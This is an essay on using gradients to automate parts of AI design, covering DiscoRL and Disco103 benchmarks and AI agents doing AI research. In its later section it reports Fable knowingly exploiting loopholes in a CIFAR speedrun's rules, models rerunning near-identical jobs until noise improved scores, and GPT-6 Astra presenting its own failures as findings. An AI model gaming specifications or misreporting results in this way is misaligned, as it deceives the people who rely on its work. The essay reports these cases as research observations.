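Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game shown as text symbols, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. They look very different from Atari games and have different actions. Oh et al. report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing rules on several benchmarks, including new environments. It also worked for agents with many more weights and more training data than those used to discover it. As with LPG, using more environments, and more varied ones, for discovery produced a better rule.

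Disco103's strong results on Atari and ProcGen are weaker evidence of transfer than its results on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Its meta-training included Atari and ProcGen, so only the agents were new in those tests.

The predictions with no preset meaning also differed from an ordinary value function. They carried information about large rewards moderately far in the future and about how varied the agent's later actions would be.

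### What discovery cost

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPUv3 cores running for 60 hours. That is 122,880 core-hours, 320 times as many as LPG needed on an older chip. At two cores per chip, it is 61,440 chip-hours, about a fiftieth of what VeLO's meta-training took with evolution strategies. VeLO had more weights and was trained on very different tasks, so this ratio is only weak evidence that differentiating took less compute than evolution strategies.

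Discovering the rule also took a large amount of experience. Disco57 reached its best version after about 600 million steps in each of 57 games, or 34 billion in total. Developers who only want to use a rule can skip this process, since Google DeepMind has released the weights of Disco103. But redesigning the meta-network would mean repeating the discovery.

Gaspard, an independent researcher, tried the procedure on a much smaller scale, with less than 1% as much experience. The environments were 16 games generated by random neural networks. In each, one network computes the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and two others determine the reward. Discovery took about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule, GREMLIN, taught agents better than its untrained version did on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. The procedure can therefore improve a rule without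 a large laboratory's resources, although this was a single run and GREMLIN was not competitive with established rules.

### Disco103 against DQN

Gaspard also compared both rules with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that learns the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest value. In Acrobot, the task is to swing up a jointed arm. LunarLander is a landing task, and the other four are Atari games. The table shows average scores over five agents, and higher is better.

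| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better than Disco103 on four tasks and worse on Qbert and Seaquest. The Seaquest gap was small compared with the differences between individual agents. On Breakout, Disco103 did barely better than an untrained rule, even though Breakout was one of the games used to discover Disco103.

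These conditions were far from those DiscoRL was made for. The agents were small networks that received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images and trained for 4 million steps, a fifth of the shortest lifetime in DiscoRL's meta-training. Disco103 may need larger agents and more experience. Still, a developer with a small budget would have done better with DQN on most of these tasks.

### Adapting to a change

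Disco103's memory lasts for an agent's whole lifetime, which might help it adapt when the environment changes. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested this memory on Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object. With the memory intact, agents learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, agents learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000. The rule had therefore learned to use its memory to cope with very small rewards.

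Luo then reversed the controls halfway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover far better than DQN, but much of the difference came from its smaller replay buffer, the store of past experience from which an agent keeps learning. DQN's buffer held 100,000 steps, and the controls changed after 87,000. For the next 50,000 steps, most of the stored experience still came from the old controls, so DQN kept learning the wrong moves. Disco103's buffer held only 28,672 steps, so it replaced the outdated experience much sooner.

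The table shows Disco103's lead over DQN in average score after the change, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. In a second experiment, Luo moved the reward instead of reversing the controls.

| DQN's replay buffer | Controls reversed | Reward moved |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | +0.516 | +0.484 |
| 28,672 steps, as for Disco103 | −0.090 | +0.070 |
| 100,000 steps, emptied at the change | −0.315 | −0.090 |

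With buffers of equal size, DQN recovered better from the reversed controls, while Disco103 kept a small lead when the reward moved. Emptying the buffer put DQN ahead in both cases, but this requires knowing when the change happens. Disco103's large apparent advantage came mostly from the buffer size, which people chose, rather than from the learned rule.

Other tests gave mixed results. Disco103 beat DQN in a version of Catch that never restarts, but lost to it in a tracking task. In a test of exploration, where an agent must make a long series of correct moves to find the only reward, Disco103 got no further than DQN or A2C. Luo also tried to train agents on the Atari game Pong from images, and all 30 runs failed. The runs lasted about a million steps, and the first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding to its input, so the failure is weak evidence about Disco103 itself.

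### Learning alongside other agents

Disco103 was discovered with one agent in each environment. When several agents learn together, each one's environment changes as the others improve. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a standard hand-designed algorithm for training several agents together. On three simple tasks with eight random seeds each, Disco103 had a lower average return than MAPPO in all 24 comparisons.

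Longer training helped Disco103 in a navigation task where two agents must each reach a goal. It was far behind MAPPO after about 131,000 steps, but after about a million its return was slightly higher, 1.83 compared with 1.74. Even then, both agents reached their goals in only 68% of episodes with Disco103, compared with 95% with MAPPO. Luo and Li explain that the Disco103 agents settled for positions that reduced their distance from the goals without reaching both.

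In Overcooked, a game where two cooks prepare soup together, teams trained with Disco103 scored 2.8 and teams trained with MAPPO scored 18.5. With unfamiliar partners, Disco103's agents scored 10.0 and MAPPO's scored 3.0. Luo and Li attribute this to MAPPO's agents learning rigid habits that made them collide with new partners. However, untrained agents scored about 13 with the same partners, some of which could make soup without help. Disco103's agents may therefore have hindered their partners less than MAPPO's did partly because they had learned less.

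The evidence for Disco103 is better in a flocking task, where agents shelter each other from the wind. Training with Disco103 raised the return with unfamiliar partners by 0.80, compared with 0.25 for MAPPO. So the rule can be useful when several agents learn together, but it is not a general replacement for an algorithm designed for that setting.

### Transfer to language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to make language models better at tasks such as mathematics. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular update rules are special cases of one method, which uses gradients to raise a scaled probability of a correct answer. One of these rules is GRPO, which compares each answer with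 others to the same prompt.

To show that a rule discovered in games transfers to language models, researchers would have to freeze the rule, use it to train a pretrained language model, and beat a well-tuned GRPO on new problems with equal computation. The result should hold for several random seeds and model sizes, and the model should keep its other abilities. Discovering a rule on small language models and using it on large ones would also be valuable, but it would only show transfer across model sizes.

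Nobody has publicly shown either kind of transfer. The closest attempt is a toy example on the PyPI page for an early version of *disco-torch*. It uses Disco103 to train a one-layer transformer with about 141,000 weights to write sequences of eight increasing digits, and the page reports 86% success. The sample sequence, 0, 1, 5, 6, 5, 7, 8, 9, rises at six of its seven steps, which is also 86%, so the figure may count steps instead of complete sequences. The model had no pretraining, and the page gives no comparison with GRPO. The developer's forum post, *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, mentions training language models as a reason for the project but gives no results.

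The number of outputs Disco103 requires is one obstacle to using it with language models. An Atari agent with 18 actions produces fewer than 23,000 numbers per step. For a language model, each possible next token is an action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the model would have to produce about 120 million numbers for the learned predictions and value estimates each time it wrote a token. Predicting the next policy would add 10 billion more, because it requires a probability for every token after every possible token.

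Pretraining creates another difficulty. *GRPO-λ* (2025) explains that a language model already has a good policy when reinforcement learning begins, while a newly added value function has to catch up, which can slow training. GRPO avoids this by having no value function. Disco103 would add a value function and more than a thousand other new predictions, and it was meta-trained on agents that learned their policy and predictions together from the start. A rule for language models would probably need fewer outputs and meta-training on pretrained models, which would mean redesigning the meta-network and running discovery again.

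## Which design decisions a gradient can reach

DiscoRL used gradients to learn most of a reinforcement learning rule, but people chose which outputs an agent must have and wrote the loss that trains its value estimates. In data weighting, architecture search and learned optimizers, gradients similarly adjust some decisions and people make the rest. The share of AI design that gradients could take over depends on which decisions they can adjust and how much compute each adjustment takes.

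### Three kinds of design decision

| Kind of decision | Examples | How a gradient reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Learning rates, penalty strengths, the weights of a learned optimizer | Directly |
| Discrete but relaxable | How many copies of an example to train on, which listed operation to use | Through a weight or a mixture |
| No useful relaxation so far | A new kind of layer, a change to the training code, a new objective | It doesn't |

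Learning rates, penalty strengths and the weights inside a learned optimizer are continuous, so they have meta-gradients as they are. The loss may still be too jagged for those gradients to be useful.

Relaxation works best when the final design can keep the in-between settings. A model can be trained on a dataset in which one example has a weight of 1.3, so Driss and colleagues could keep the example weights they had learned. A network that runs eight operations on every edge takes too much compute to keep, so DARTS has to reduce each mixture to a single operation, and that step caused much of its trouble. Engstrom and colleagues also rounded their data choices, to whole copies of examples, but they did so at every outer step and then trained a new model, so the next meta-gradient could correct any damage.

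Nobody has found a useful continuous relaxation for inventing a new kind of layer or rewriting the training code. A gradient measures how the result changes between a setting and its neighbours, so someone must first define those neighbours. A program can blend the outputs of two layers only after someone has written both, and code with a half-made edit usually doesn't run. Objectives are a partial exception, since FRODO and DiscoRL learned parts of the inner loop's objective. But people supplied the outer objective, and a third loop to tune it would need its own criterion.

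People can sometimes turn a decision that a gradient can't reach into one that it can. Adam is a few lines of handwritten code, which a gradient couldn't have rewritten. Replacing those lines with a small network turned the update rule into a few hundred continuous weights, which a gradient can adjust. But people then had to make new decisions, such as which running averages to give the network and whether to orthogonalize its output.

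### What a meta-gradient saves

In the earlier 10,000-step example, REPLAY's five training runs and its backward recurrence together take about as much compute as eight training runs, however many metaparameters there are. The table compares this with nudging each metaparameter separately.

| Metaparameters | Runs to nudge each one | Runs for a meta-gradient | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 8 | None |
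| 100 | 101 | 8 | 13-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 8 | 125-fold |
| 270,679 | 270,680 | 8 | 34,000-fold |

This explains why gradients only matched a grid search on the CIFAR-10 learning-rate schedule. People already knew the general shape of a good schedule, so they could describe it with four numbers. Trying five or six values of each takes about 1,000 runs. Gradient descent could adjust many points along the schedule separately, but the schedule from the grid search apparently left little room for improvement.

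Gradients have done better than the alternatives at choosing training data, where nobody can describe a good choice with four numbers. The 34,000-fold saving is relative to nudging 270,679 data weights one at a time, which no developer would do, so it does not mean a much better model. The realistic alternative is a low-compute ranking method such as LESS, which the meta-gradient beat only slightly.

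A gradient is most valuable when there are many settings, each one matters separately, and nobody knows a short rule for choosing them. Having many settings isn't enough by itself, since Lorraine and colleagues gained little by tuning 1.7 million hyperparameters instead of seven.

### Counting the outer steps

Each outer update needs a new meta-gradient. At eight runs per update, the 50 updates to the CIFAR-10 schedule would take about 400 runs.

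Ordinary training can make thousands of updates because each one uses only a small batch of examples. With a 10,000-step run, one exact outer update takes as much compute as 80,000 inner updates, or eight training runs, so 10,000 outer updates would take as much as 80,000 training runs. The cheap gradient principle still applies to the outer loop, since the compute needed for a meta-gradient doesn't grow with the number of metaparameters. But each meta-gradient differentiates a whole training run, which takes so much compute that researchers can make only tens of exact updates rather than thousands.

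Truncation greatly reduces the compute needed for each outer update, but it introduces short-horizon bias. The DataRater, for instance, learns from two training steps at a time. The other way to save compute is to run the outer loop on a small model and reuse the result on a large one. If each small run takes a thousandth of the large run's compute, 400 small runs add 40% to the compute of the large run.

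That saving depends on the small model's best settings also working for the large one. If developers increase the training data in proportion to the model, a thousandfold difference in compute corresponds to about a 32-fold difference in parameters. Driss and colleagues tested their data weights across a 14-fold difference. Using an even smaller model would further reduce the compute needed for the outer loop, but its best settings would be less likely to suit the large model.

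### Evolution, distillation and language models

Gradients also have to compete with other ways of running the outer loop. Goldie and colleagues compared several of them on five learned components of reinforcement learning:

- LPO, which replaces the part of PPO (a standard hand-designed algorithm) that discourages large changes in the policy
- a simple optimizer that receives only a weight, its gradient and averages of past gradients
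- OPEN, an optimizer with 20 inputs, including how far training has progressed and how inactive a neuron has become
- a version of OPEN with a memory
- LPG, the learned rule from 2020

Each component had a neural network whose weights came from evolution strategies, or from meta-gradients in the case of LPG. Distillation then trained a second network, either the same size or with layers half as wide, to imitate the first. For the components without memory, a short mathematical formula was also fitted to the first network's outputs.

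In the remaining method, Goldie and colleagues gave o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, a known algorithm such as PPO or Adam and a description of the available inputs. The model proposed a new algorithm in code, received its score and tried again.

The researchers meta-trained the components without memory on either a simulated walking robot called Ant or four simplified Atari games. They then tested these components in other environments, including different robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game. The table shows which methods did best.

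| Component | Training environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | Evolution and distillation | Language model |
| Simple optimizer | Language model | Language model |
| OPEN without memory | Evolution and distillation | Evolution and distillation |
| OPEN with memory | Evolution | Language model |
| LPG | Not compared | Distillation, by a small margin |

The language model did well when there were few inputs and their meaning was clear. It failed badly on OPEN without memory, where many of its programs produced errors. For LPG, it had nothing to start from, because no known algorithm uses predictions without a preset meaning. Its successful algorithms also stayed close to their starting points. Its two LPO replacements resembled PPO, and its best version of OPEN with memory was nearly Adam. This similarity probably helped them work in new environments, since people had developed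 PPO and Adam for a wide range of tasks.

Distilling into a network of the same size sometimes improved results in new environments, and it needed no further experience because the inputs were synthetic. It could not fix a bad original network, and it worked poorly for OPEN with memory, which runs throughout an agent's training. Distilling into formulas failed when there were more than a few inputs.

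Language models need far fewer trials than blind search over programs. The blind search that produced Lion, a human-readable optimizer, evaluated 30,000 programs in a single attempt, even though it started from optimizers people had designed. Systems based on language models usually evaluate tens of programs. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend language models for components with few, understandable inputs, and learned networks for components with many inputs.

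The comparison has limitations. Each method had one meta-training run per setting, and the language model's programs used learning rates that the researchers had tuned for each environment. The language model was o3-mini, and current models are much stronger. The study also doesn't compare gradients with evolution or language models on the same component, because only LPG used meta-gradients.

### Changing designs by writing code

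AI systems now change AI designs mainly by writing code, running it and using the score to decide what to try next. This method doesn't need a continuous relaxation of the design choices, so it can reach the decisions that gradients can't.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week test of two coding agents on a public contest to train a small language model to a target loss in as few steps as possible. The agents could change only the optimizer, schedules, initialization and some hyperparameters. They made about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

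People later lowered the record to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested 18 models, starting from 3,290 steps. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. The next best model, Opus 5, closed 54%. The agents had no internet access, and Prime Intellect found that no run produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

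In a similar contest for CIFAR-10, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable cut the fastest training time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds by reducing image resolution. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, sometimes knowingly, so people had to regrade much of its work.

These contests have a clear score and a working program to improve. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something closer to inventing a new objective. They gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new way of training language models after pretraining. The benchmark was a method that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither Fable 5 nor Sol had read. Sol achieved at most 15% of that method's gains at equal training time, apparently by reusing older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated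 nearly identical runs until random variation produced a better score. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still fell short of the method's gains, so implementing an idea was also difficult.

The research group Epoch AI found related weaknesses when it tried models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

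But the models are improving quickly, and people can catch some of these errors. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 to speed up a fine-tuning script needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6.

Coding agents and gradients have complementary strengths. An agent has to guess what to change from a trial run's score and logs, while a meta-gradient gives a slope for every metaparameter. But an agent can propose an operation that nobody listed. It could also leave the numerical tuning to gradients and write the relaxation that a gradient method needs, or look for a smoother training routine.

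### The case for extending gradients to design

In 2015, researchers computed exact meta-gradients through about 100 training steps, and by 2025 they computed them through thousands. They still can't do this for full-scale pretraining, but memory limits no longer rule out large problems.

Some results also carry over from small problems to larger ones, including Driss and colleagues' data weights and DiscoRL's rule. DiscoRL is the best evidence for using gradient descent to make design decisions, because its rule kept improving as researchers added environments. Gradient descent on weights became so powerful partly because its results improved steadily with more data and compute. If learned rules do the same, researchers could improve an outer loop mostly by scaling it up.

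Some design decisions have also moved from code into continuous weights, which supports the case. Update rules and parts of the reinforcement learning objective have already moved, and other components might follow.

The complexity brake, Allen and Greaves's expectation that progress would slow as specialised knowledge accumulated, barely applies to decisions that gradients can reach. Computing a meta-gradient for millions of settings requires no more understanding than computing one for ten. Engstrom and colleagues did not need a theory of why one web image helps a model more than another, and nobody had to understand DiscoRL's predictions before using them.

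### Objections and replies

#### People build the search space

DARTS can only recombine operations that people have listed, and in its original search space even random combinations were about as accurate as the ones it found. On this view, people make the important design decisions first and use gradient descent only for a small one at the end.

The objection that gradient descent only searches a space people built is strong against architecture search and weaker against learned update rules. Training a network's weights also happens within a space people built, namely the architecture, but that space contains much more. The same transformer can learn to translate, write programs or play chess, depending on its weights, while a DARTS cell can only become a different arrangement of eight operations. Learned update rules are closer to the transformer in this respect, since DiscoRL's predictions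 came to represent information that an ordinary value function lacks. Where the objection holds, the need for human ideas can still slow progress, because someone has to think of a better operation first.

#### The outer loss is a proxy

A meta-gradient improves only what the outer loss measures, and for language models that is usually text prediction. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer objected to OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss to set limits on the pace of AI development. He argued that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Text prediction therefore misses much of what makes the models capable.

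The omission seems to be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Changes in how the models divide text into tokens may partly explain this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight models with equal text-prediction scores, results on a combined index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). An outer loop that measured only text prediction would not have selected for the design changes behind that improvement.

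Text prediction is still a useful proxy for pretraining decisions. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and it has worked well in the inner loop for years. The outer loop can also use other measures. Driss and colleagues, for example, tuned data weights for how well a reward model ranked other models. Using the final model's coding ability would be harder because the outer loop would have to cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning brings back the sampling correction and its noise.

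Deciding what a capable model should do, and finding a measure that reflects it, takes judgement, which slows progress somewhat. But a proxy can be good enough without being based on a theory of intelligence, as text prediction was.

#### Each outer step is too expensive

Exact meta-gradients allow few outer updates, and some design problems appear only in large models or long runs, where those updates take the most compute. An outer loop that trains only small models can't correct a problem those models don't have. Before Hyperball, for example, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank with scale.

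Developers can run the outer loop once and use the result many times. Celo2's meta-training took a few GPU-hours, and anyone can now use Disco103 without repeating its discovery. Outer steps that need a lot of compute would slow an AI that was improving AI, but they support Allen and Greaves less than they might seem to, because a shortage of compute, unlike a shortage of understanding, eases as chips improve and budgets grow.

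#### Gradients need stabilizers that people designed

Most of these methods fail unless people adjust the setup by hand. REPLAY needed modified networks and a modified Adam, LPG needed several penalties, and Celo2 relied on normalization and random rescaling.

Ordinary training once had the same problem. Engstrom and colleagues compare their changes to skip connections and better starting weights, which people also had to invent before gradient descent could train deep networks reliably. Those inventions worked for a great many models, and stabilizers for the outer loop might prove just as reusable.

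How much this matters for the brake depends on how people find stabilizers. µP came from mathematical analysis, so understanding came before the improvement, as Allen and Greaves would expect. Engstrom and colleagues found their smooth training routines by trial and error. Coding agents can already do that kind of trial and error, but they have not yet shown that they can do the kind of analysis that led to µP and use it to make an outer loop stable.
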